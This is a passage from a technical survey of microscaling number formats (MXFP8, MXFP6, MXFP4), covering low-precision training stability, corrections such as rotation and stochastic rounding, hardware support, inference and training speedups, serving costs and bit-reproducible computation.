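$$X = 2^{\lceil \log_2 (\max_i |V_i| / 448) \rceil}$$

If the largest value in a block is 500, the specification's rule gives a scale of 1, and the 500 is clipped to 448, the largest value E4M3 can represent. NVIDIA's rule divides 500 by 448 to get 1.12 and rounds that up to a scale of 2. The 500 is then scaled to 250, rounded to 256, and decoded as 512, which reduces the error from 52 to 12.

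Doubling the scale loses almost no precision in 8-bit floating point. The steps between values shrink along with the values, so only those below about one 16,000th of the block's largest value are less precise. MXFP4 loses much more because it has only eight magnitudes. Mishra and colleagues had problems training an 843-million-parameter model with the specification's rule, and rounding the scale up removed them. They suspect that clamping caused the problems.

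*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (Su, Kwun and colleagues, 2025) reports much more trouble. They trained nearly 1,000 language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using emulated MXFP8 and MXFP6 with the specification's scale rule. The BF16 runs converged, but some MX runs, mostly the larger and longer ones, suddenly diverged and never recovered.

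Su and colleagues trace part of the problem to layer normalisation, which rescales activations using learned parameters that are often very close together. If every value in an E4M3 block lies between 0.875 and 1, the specification's rule clamps them all to 0.875. But clamping can't be the whole explanation, because when a small test network was heading for divergence, doubling the scale of the affected blocks didn't prevent it.

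Keeping activations in BF16 or quantizing only the forward pass stabilised their language models. With E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, models of 160 to 540 million parameters came within 0.002 of the BF16 loss. Both changes lose speed, though, because a chip can use its MX circuits only when both inputs to a multiplication are in MX. With BF16 activations it can't use them at all, and with forward-only quantization it uses them for one multiplication in three.

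The two studies also quantized different things. Mishra and colleagues converted only the inputs to linear layers, while Su and colleagues also converted the normalisation parameters and the multiplications inside attention. That difference and the scale rule may explain much of the disagreement, but neither team tested the other's set-up.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, also provides some evidence from native hardware. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) describes training Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight NVIDIA B200 processors, using MXFP8 for text generation and all three training multiplications. The reward curves closely overlapped those for BF16, and generation was faster.

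### MXFP4 on native hardware

Researchers have mainly tried two corrections for 4-bit training. One is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, 2.4 lies between the E2M1 values 2 and 3, so it becomes 3 with a probability of 40% and 2 otherwise. Rounding to nearest would always give 2, and such errors can build up over many training steps instead of cancelling. However, stochastic rounding adds more noise to each individual value.

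The other correction is the Hadamard rotation, which also helped MXFP4 at inference. For the weight gradient, software rotates dY and X along the token dimension.

A deterministic rotation always uses the same pattern of additions and subtractions, so some inputs can produce an outlier where there was none. For instance, sixteen values of 1 become a single 4 and fifteen zeros. A randomised rotation first flips signs at random, which makes this unlikely, so in theory it should be safer.

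Cim, Arora and colleagues found the opposite in *Pretraining Large Language Models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (May 2026). They trained Llama 3.1-8B from scratch on AMD's MI355X, which multiplies MXFP4 blocks natively. They moved the three multiplications from FP8 to MXFP4 in stages and counted how many more tokens the model needed to reach a fixed target. The paper describes the target as a perplexity of 3.3, but 3.3 is almost certainly a loss.

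| Multiplications in MXFP4 | No correction | Stochastic rounding | Randomised rotation | Deterministic rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% | 8–9% |
| Forward and activation gradient | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| All three | 26–27% | did not converge | did not converge | 8–9% |

Quantizing the weight-gradient multiplication caused most of the degradation, and only the deterministic rotation repaired it. Cim and colleagues argue that randomness adds error to a calculation that outliers have already distorted, but they don't measure this directly. Oddly, the table shows that with the deterministic rotation, training needed slightly fewer tokens when all three multiplications were quantized than when two were. That may be variation between runs, in which case differences of a point or two mean little.

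With the rotation, training steps ran 20% faster than in FP8, but the run needed 8–9% more tokens. Overall, it took about 9–10% less time (1.08/1.20 to 1.09/1.20 of the FP8 time), a modest gain measured on native hardware. Without the rotation, the 26–27% more tokens needed would have more than cancelled a 20% faster step.

### The conflicting result from October

Five months later, another team at AMD succeeded with the methods that had failed in May. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report training a model with the gpt-oss-20b architecture from scratch in simulated MXFP4. They used 32 × 32 blocks for weights, a randomised rotation for the weight gradient and stochastic rounding for gradients. In one comparison, adding both the rotation and stochastic rounding lowered the loss from 3.438 to 3.390, compared with about 3.37 for BF16.

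This recipe needed 20% more steps than BF16 to reach a loss of 3.34. Adding weight de-oscillation cut the extra steps to 5%. Oscillation occurs when a master weight sits near the boundary between two MXFP4 values. For example, if the scaled weight drifts back and forth between 2.49 and 2.51, its rounded value keeps jumping between 2 and 3, and these jumps disturb the rest of the network.

De-oscillation detects this by adding up how far each master weight and its rounded value move over 200 steps. When the rounded value moves more than 4 times as far as the master weight, the software sets the master weight to its current rounded value, well away from the boundary. In the example, the rounded value moves 50 times as far. Wang and colleagues turn de-oscillation on after 2,000 steps. It uses extra memory but no extra matrix multiplications.

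The improvement from 20% to 5% is smaller than it sounds. Wang and colleagues measured the loss only once every 768 steps. BF16 reached the target at the 20th check, MXFP4 with de-oscillation at the 21st, and MXFP4 without it at the 24th, so 5% was the smallest overhead they could have detected. After 16,128 steps, the losses were 3.328 for BF16, 3.335 for MXFP4 with de-oscillation, and 3.342 for MXFP4 without it.

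They also found that more accurate arithmetic in a single layer doesn't guarantee better training. The extra scale for each run of 128 numbers, which Chhugani and colleagues had used to improve MXFP4 inference, reduced the error of individual multiplications more than any other technique but lowered the training loss by only 0.004.

The two AMD studies differ in many ways, any of which could explain the conflict over randomness.

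| | Cim and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1-8B, dense | gpt-oss-20b, mixture-of-experts |
| Baseline | FP8 | BF16 |
| Hardware | MI355X, native MXFP4 | MI300X, simulated MXFP4 |
| Weight blocks | describe 1D and 32 × 32 layouts, without specifying which they used | 32 × 32 |
| Where the rotation applies | every MXFP4 multiplication | weight gradient only |
| Stochastic rounding and randomised rotation | tested separately | used together |

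Nobody has varied these one at a time, but a simulation by Huawei researchers suggests that a dense architecture alone doesn't make the random methods fail. In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B on 50 billion tokens in MXFP4, using a randomised rotation, stochastic rounding and a scale rule that avoids clamping. The final loss was 1.44% higher than with BF16.

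In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, the rotation helped most, narrowing the gap to BF16 by 2.56 percentage points. The scale rule narrowed it by 1.05 points and stochastic rounding alone by only 0.10. Avoiding clamping also matters for stochastic rounding, which is correct on average only for values between two representable ones, because a clamped value always comes out too small in magnitude.

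### Comparison with NVFP4 training

NVFP4 has a much longer record in pretraining. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of the loss of an FP8 run for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, against 62.62% for FP8, but did worse on coding (56.67% against 59.52%). Wang and colleagues took three techniques from this recipe: stochastic rounding for gradients, a randomised rotation for the weight gradient and square blocks for weights. The recipe also keeps 16% of the linear layers in BF16.

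NVIDIA has since used NVFP4 for the whole pretraining run of a released model. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), switching that model to MXFP8 late in training lowered the loss but didn't improve its benchmark scores. For a later model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a loss gap of at most 0.28% relative to BF16 at checkpoints after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens.

Longer NVFP4 runs are a reason for caution about the MXFP4 results, since Wang and colleagues trained on only about 2 billion tokens and Taghian and colleagues on 50 billion. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared NVFP4 recipes over as many as 1 trillion tokens, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4 trained normally at first, then diverged after 300 billion tokens. However, not every model needs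 some layers in high precision. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a model of a different design that trained on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without keeping its first or last layers in higher precision, about 20% faster than in BF16.

In direct comparisons, NVFP4 performs slightly better than MXFP4 or no better. Taghian and colleagues trained three models in both formats, with nearly every linear layer in 4 bits. The final loss was 1.44% to 1.75% higher than BF16's with MXFP4 and 0.99% to 1.26% higher with NVFP4. Wang and colleagues found that, with the same corrections, both formats needed 20% more training steps than BF16.

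Developers can also mix formats. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* described training the company's Inkling 2 Small model with NVFP4 in the expert layers' forward pass and MXFP8 in the backward pass. The backward pass averages over many tokens, so random errors largely cancel, but a consistent bias can compound across layers and training steps. The mixture made pretraining 8% faster and reinforcement learning 20% faster than using MXFP8 throughout.

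### Replacing the power-of-two scale

Some researchers would rather change the format than add more corrections. HiFloat4, the Huawei format that Taghian and colleagues tested, groups 64 numbers under one 8-bit scale and adds a one-bit adjustment for each group of eight and each group of four. It takes 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the final loss was 1.55% above BF16's with HiFloat4 and no corrections, and 1.79% above it with MXFP4 and all three corrections. Adding a rotation reduced HiFloat4's gap to 1.19%. No chip supports the format yet, so these results also come from simulation.

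Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, propose a smaller change to NVFP4. A scale is never negative, so NVFP4's E4M3 scale wastes its sign bit. UE5M3 keeps the three mantissa bits and uses the sign bit as a fifth exponent bit, which raises the largest scale from 448 to 61,440. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 billion tokens in emulation, with no rotation and all the linear layers inside the network in 4 bits. The final training loss was 2.309, compared with 2.347 for NVIDIA's NVFP4 recipe and 2.265 for BF16.

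With blocks of 32 instead of 16, the loss was 2.324, still below NVFP4's. That version takes 4.25 bits per number, the same as MXFP4, plus a negligible amount for a scale shared by the whole tensor. The result suggests that MXFP4's coarse scale hurts training more than its larger blocks do, which fits the error measurements at inference. But Hu and colleagues didn't train an MXFP4 model, they ran each configuration only once, and their runs ended well before the 300 billion tokens after which Agrusa and colleagues' model diverged.

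## Which chips support MX formats, and how much do they save?

AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Amazon and Huawei now multiply MX blocks natively. On most of them, MXFP4's theoretical peak speed is roughly four to eight times that of BF16, but when AMD ran whole models on one of its chips, the speedup was about 1.3 times. The memory savings are more dependable than the speedup.

### Native support and peak rates

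On a chip with native MX support, the matrix unit takes the elements and scales of two blocks as input, multiplies the blocks and adds up the products, usually in FP32. On other chips, software first has to convert the blocks to a wider format, and the multiplication then runs at that format's speed. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips support MXFP8, MXFP6 and MXFP4. Mishra and colleagues report that Blackwell does matrix arithmetic at twice the BF16 rate in MXFP8 and MXFP6, and at four times the BF16 rate in MXFP4. On Blackwell, MXFP6 takes about a quarter less memory than MXFP8 but is no faster at arithmetic.

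AMD's MI355X, launched in June 2025, runs MXFP6 as fast as MXFP4. AMD lists 10.1 PFLOPS (10.1 million billion operations per second) for both, and 5 PFLOPS for MXFP8. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that 6-bit arithmetic shares circuits with 4-bit arithmetic on the MI355X, but with 8-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip. For the next-generation MI455X, introduced in 2026, AMD lists MXFP6 at the slower MXFP8 rate.

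The table gives peak rates in PFLOPS. The figures for the other chips come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*, Huawei, and Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*.

| Chip | BF16 | MXFP8 | MXFP6 | MXFP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 5 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 8 TB/s |
| AMD MI455X | 5.03 | 20.13 | 20.13 | 40.26 | 23.3 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 0.671 | 2.517 | – | 2.517 | 4.9 TB/s |
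| Huawei Ascend 950 | – | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| Meta MTIA 450 (announced) | 3.5 | 7 | – | 21 | 18.4 TB/s |

Amazon's Trainium3, generally available since December 2025, has the same peak rate for MXFP4 and MXFP8, so using MXFP4 instead of MXFP8 saves only memory. The chip can also do stochastic rounding in hardware. Meta calls its formats MX4 and MX8, presumably meaning MXFP4 and MXFP8 rather than the similarly named Microsoft formats.

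The MI455X goes beyond version 1.0 of the standard by supporting blocks of 16 as well as 32, and a fractional scale for MXFP4 data. Both changes bring its 4-bit arithmetic closer to NVFP4.

Ordinary processors are further behind accelerators in supporting MX formats. AMD and Intel have agreed on ACE, a set of matrix instructions for x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. ACE has registers for scale factors, which the hardware can apply as it multiplies, according to xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026). Wccftech lists MXFP8 and MXINT8 among the formats that the first version of ACE multiplies natively. None of the accelerator makers above explicitly lists MXINT8, although it lost the least accuracy in the 2023 benchmarks.

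The x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group's *ACE v2 / AVX10.3 Architecture Specification* (2026), a draft dated 22 October, adds instructions for converting 4-bit floating-point and integer values, adds more low-precision multiplications, and improves block scaling. It describes products that AMD and Intel are still designing, and xpu.pub expects ACE to speed up AI models only modestly.

SPIR-V, an intermediate language that carries programs to graphics processors from different makers, now has the MX number types but not MX arithmetic. The Khronos Group's *SPV_EXT_ocp_microscaling_types* (2026), which the group's board approved in June, adds the MX element types, the E8M0 scale and an instruction for extracting values shorter than a byte. Programs still have to apply the scales themselves. The extension has no MX dot product because none of the participating vendors thought they could accelerate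 one, and the group left matrix operations for a later extension.

### Memory, traffic and arithmetic

An MX format can reduce the memory a model occupies, the data a chip reads from that memory, and the time the chip spends on arithmetic. These are separate savings. The reduction in memory lets gpt-oss-120b fit on a single 80 GB card, whether or not the card has native MX circuits.

Memory traffic matters most when a model generates text for one user, because the chip has to read every active weight for each new token. Five billion active weights take up 10 GB at 16 bits each and 2.66 GB at MXFP4's 4.25 bits. At 8 TB per second, the MI355X reads the 16-bit weights in 1.25 milliseconds per token and the MXFP4 weights in 0.33 milliseconds.

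Real models save less because they keep some weights in 16 bits. According to SemiAnalysis, gpt-oss-120b has 5.13 billion active parameters per token. Four of the 128 experts in each layer are active, so about 3.58 billion of these parameters are MXFP4 expert weights, which take 1.9 GB. The other 1.55 billion are in 16 bits and take 3.1 GB. The total is 5 GB, about half of what BF16 would need, although the expert weights shrink by almost three quarters.

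Arithmetic becomes the limit when a chip processes many tokens together, since it can read a weight once and use it for all of them. Each use takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a weight takes b bytes, the chip reads B bytes per second and it performs R operations per second, reading and arithmetic take equally long at

$$n = \frac{bR}{2B}$$

tokens. On the MI355X this comes to about 310 tokens for BF16 and 335 for MXFP4. With fewer tokens, MXFP4 mainly saves reading time, and with more it saves arithmetic time. Long prompts and training batches easily pass this point in a dense model. In gpt-oss-120b each expert sees on average one token in 32, so the batch has to reach roughly 10,000 tokens before arithmetic limits the expert layers.

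With MXFP4 weights and BF16 activations, the multiplications run only at the BF16 rate. On the MI355X, they become the bottleneck at a batch size of about 83 tokens.

### Why measured gains fall short of the peak

Comparing formats on the same chip is the cleanest test. AMD's *MXFP6 and MXFP4 Mixed Precision for Accelerating Dense LLMs* does this on an MI355X with vLLM, using 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers. FP8 here means ordinary FP8 with one scale per token or channel, not MXFP8. AIME is a mathematics competition.

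| Format | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens/s | Qwen3.6-27B, tokens/s | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 65,725 | 13,911 | 81.20% | 89.2% |
| FP8 | 83,253 | 16,369 | 80.44% | 86.7% |
| MXFP4 weights, MXFP6 activations | 85,049 | 17,701 | 76.42% | 85.8% |
| MXFP4 | 87,460 | 18,010 | 62.55% | 80.0% |

MXFP4 was 1.33 times as fast as BF16 on Llama and 1.29 times as fast on Qwen, although its peak rate is four times BF16's. It was only 5% faster than FP8 on Llama and 10% faster on Qwen, a small gain given that it lost 18 points on GSM8K. Six-bit activations recovered most of those points and reduced speed by 2–3%, as expected on a chip that runs four-bit and six-bit formats at the same rate.

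Speed per token can also overstate the saving per answer. On the AIME problems, the MXFP4 model generated 482 tokens per second, 1.85 times the BF16 model's 260. But the MXFP4 model wrote 17% more tokens, and 24 of its 120 attempts hit the length limit without an answer, compared with 11 for BF16. The test took 3 hours 25 minutes with MXFP4 and 5 hours 25 minutes with BF16, so MXFP4 was only about 1.6 times as fast overall.

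Part of the shortfall comes from work that the short format doesn't speed up. If operations that take a third of the running time ran four times faster and the rest stayed the same, the overall speedup would be 1.33 times, which is what AMD measured on Llama. Many models keep their embedding and output layers in 16 bits, and the MXFP8 training recipe from Mishra and colleagues also keeps softmax and the multiplications inside attention in high precision.

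Conversion adds work because software has to quantize the activations while the model runs. AMD's first version of the mixed MXFP4 and MXFP6 code barely matched BF16 on Llama. It overtook FP8 only after engineers wrote a faster conversion routine and tuned the multiplication for each matrix shape.

Attention is harder to speed up with FP4. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, and multiplies the probabilities by values. Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, explains that running both multiplications in FP4 doesn't automatically make attention faster on Blackwell, because between them the chip still has to find the largest score, compute exponentials, choose block scales and pack the 4-bit results. As the multiplications take less time, these steps become the bottleneck.

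Because the chip immediately rounds each exponential to one of eight values, Hu replaces the accurate calculation for most scores with a fast linear function that gives the E2M1 value directly. On an NVIDIA GB200, this made the forward pass of attention up to 2.13 times as fast as BF16.

The method stores the probabilities in MXFP4 because MXFP4's scale covers a wide range, and most probabilities in a long text are tiny. In Hu's simulation with 4,096 tokens, NVFP4's E4M3 scale rounded to zero in 99.6% of blocks, erasing their values, while MXFP4's power-of-two scale never rounded to zero. An extra correction for each row prevents this in NVFP4 and makes it more accurate than MXFP4 (11% error against 15%), but adds work to the slowest stage.

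The gain was smaller in training, where Hu's methods made a complete update of an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip up to 1.14 times as fast. In training across several chips, every run that used MXFP4 for probabilities and values diverged, so Hu kept both in FP8.

### Serving costs on Blackwell and the MI355X

Two benchmarks of gpt-oss-120b differ on which chip is the better buy. The first, from SemiAnalysis, used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Its token counts include the prompts. A chip can serve more users at once if each user accepts slower output, so the table compares chips at the same output speed per user.

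| Tokens/s per user | B200, tokens/s per chip | MI355X, tokens/s per chip | B200, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 32,860 | 23,358 | $0.015 | $0.018 |
| 171 | 20,448 | 13,182 | $0.024 | $0.032 |
| 238 | 13,725 | 3,911 | $0.035 | $0.107 |

The cost comparison uses hourly rates of $1.73 for a B200 and $1.50 for an MI355X. According to SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — B200 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar*, these are the costs to a large cloud company that owns its chips, based on a July 2026 survey. At the slowest of the three speeds, the B200 also produced 72% more tokens per megawatt than the MI355X.

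Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic 2* (2026) reports that the MI355X had 1.30 times the B200's throughput and produced 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar. Signal65 ran AMD's ATOM software on the MI355X, hosted by an AMD-focused cloud provider, and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM on the B200. It assumed rental prices of $4.71 per hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200, and this price gap accounts for most of the difference in tokens per dollar. With SemiAnalysis's hourly costs, the same throughput would give the MI355X 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar.

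Software probably explains part of the remaining difference. SemiAnalysis doesn't name the serving software alongside its headline figures. It calls ATOM promising but notes that it has yet to serve production traffic. Signal65's result is less relevant to a buyer who can't use ATOM.

Both chips multiply MXFP4 natively, so neither comparison measures what the format saves. Comparisons with chips that lack native MX support come closer. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B — H200 vs MI355X* reports that, at 92 tokens per second per user, the MI355X processed 3.9 times as many tokens per second as NVIDIA's H200 and cost $0.016 per million tokens, compared with $0.050 for the H200. At 83 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis reports 6.9 times the throughput for the B200 as for AMD's MI300X. The H200 and MI300X also belong to an earlier generation, so these ratios include the effects of every other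 improvement as well as the format.

### Savings in training

Training has more arithmetic to speed up, though the MXFP4 run on the MI355X saved only 9–10% of training time once its extra tokens are counted. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI uses MXFP8 on NVIDIA's B300, another Blackwell chip. MXFP8 speeds up the large matrix multiplications, shrinks some of the activations saved for the backward pass, and reduces the data that chips exchange when they send tokens to experts. On 512 chips, a 1.2-trillion-parameter model reached 858 useful TFLOPS per chip with MXFP8. The runs differ in several settings at once, so that figure doesn't show how much of the speed came from the format.

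MXFP8 hardly reduces the memory that stays in use throughout training. Olmo-core keeps the main weights and the optimiser state in FP32. With Adam, the usual optimiser, that takes 4 bytes per parameter for the weight and 8 for two running averages. MXFP8 can shrink only the working copy of the weights used in multiplications, which takes 2 bytes per parameter in BF16. A single MXFP8 copy would cut the total from 14 bytes to about 13. But Mishra and colleagues keep both a row-wise and a column-wise copy, which together take 2.06 bytes, slightly more than the BF16 copy.

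The Olmo-core team therefore still discards activations in its larger models and recomputes them during the backward pass. In one test, recomputing every block cut peak memory by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth.

### Chips without native support

Older chips without 4-bit arithmetic can still use MXFP4 to reduce memory use and traffic between chips. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report training a 671-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which have no 4-bit arithmetic. They stored activations and sent them between chips in MXFP4, then converted them to FP8 for multiplication. Each activation value took 0.53 bytes to send instead of 1.03, including its share of the scale factors. Throughput rose by 12.5%, from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second per chip, and convergence was comparable to FP8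 training.

Peak activation memory fell by 11.8 GB, which the paper gives as 14.8%. The percentage probably refers to total memory, since 11.8 GB is 14.8% of about 80 GB, the full memory of a common Hopper card.

Format conversion limited how much Zhang and colleagues could gain. Going from MXFP4 to FP8 through BF16 was too slow, so they wrote code that rearranges the bits directly. It combines four MXFP4 blocks into one FP8 block of 128 values, uses the largest of the four scales, and lowers the exponents of values from the other blocks to compensate. In the backward pass, conversion would have taken more time than the smaller messages saved, so they left gradient communication in FP8.

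vLLM's *Announcing Humming* (2026) introduces an inference library for quantized models that runs on NVIDIA chips from the Turing generation (2018) onwards. Humming supports many combinations of low-bit weights with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit activations, and selects a routine for the chip and batch size. Its developers, Ant Group and the vLLM community, report that it is significantly faster than existing libraries on many workloads. On a chip without 4-bit circuits, such routines can speed up small batches because they read less data, but large batches still run at the speed of the chip's wider arithmetic.

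### Getting the same bits on different chips

Because the standard doesn't fix the order of additions, the same MXFP4 calculation can give different results on different chips. For example, FP32 can't represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, and adding another 1 still changes nothing. Adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. Fixing the order isn't enough to make the results match, since vendors also round intermediate results differently.

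MXFP4 is especially sensitive to this. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) split a Qwen3 model across four chips instead of two, and 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed with MXFP4 as with BF16. This is probably because a difference in the last bit of a sum can push a value over a rounding boundary, and neighboring MXFP4 values are far apart. Such differences make it harder to debug training and harder for an auditor to check that rerunning a published training run produces the released weights.

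CertiSum relies on the exactness of many MXFP4 sums, which need no rounding. Every element is a multiple of half its block's scale, so all the products in a dot product can be written as whole numbers times a small enough common unit. If the absolute values of those whole numbers add up to less than 2²⁴, FP32 can hold every partial sum exactly, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In a 200-step training run, at least 99.2% of matrix-multiplication outputs met this limit.

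Checking every product would be slow, so CertiSum gathers statistics on each row during quantization and uses them to certify most results with little computation. It then recomputes the rest exactly. For attention and nearly all weight gradients, where certification rarely succeeds, it skips the native multiplication and uses exact routines.

Over 200 training steps, Rhyner and colleagues got bit-for-bit identical results on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. On the MI350X, the results also stayed the same no matter how the team divided the work among chips. For three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, keeping the results identical added 11.8% to 60.5% to the time per step with larger inputs and up to 77.3% with smaller ones. With the larger inputs, training was still faster than in BF16, by up to 1.24 times.
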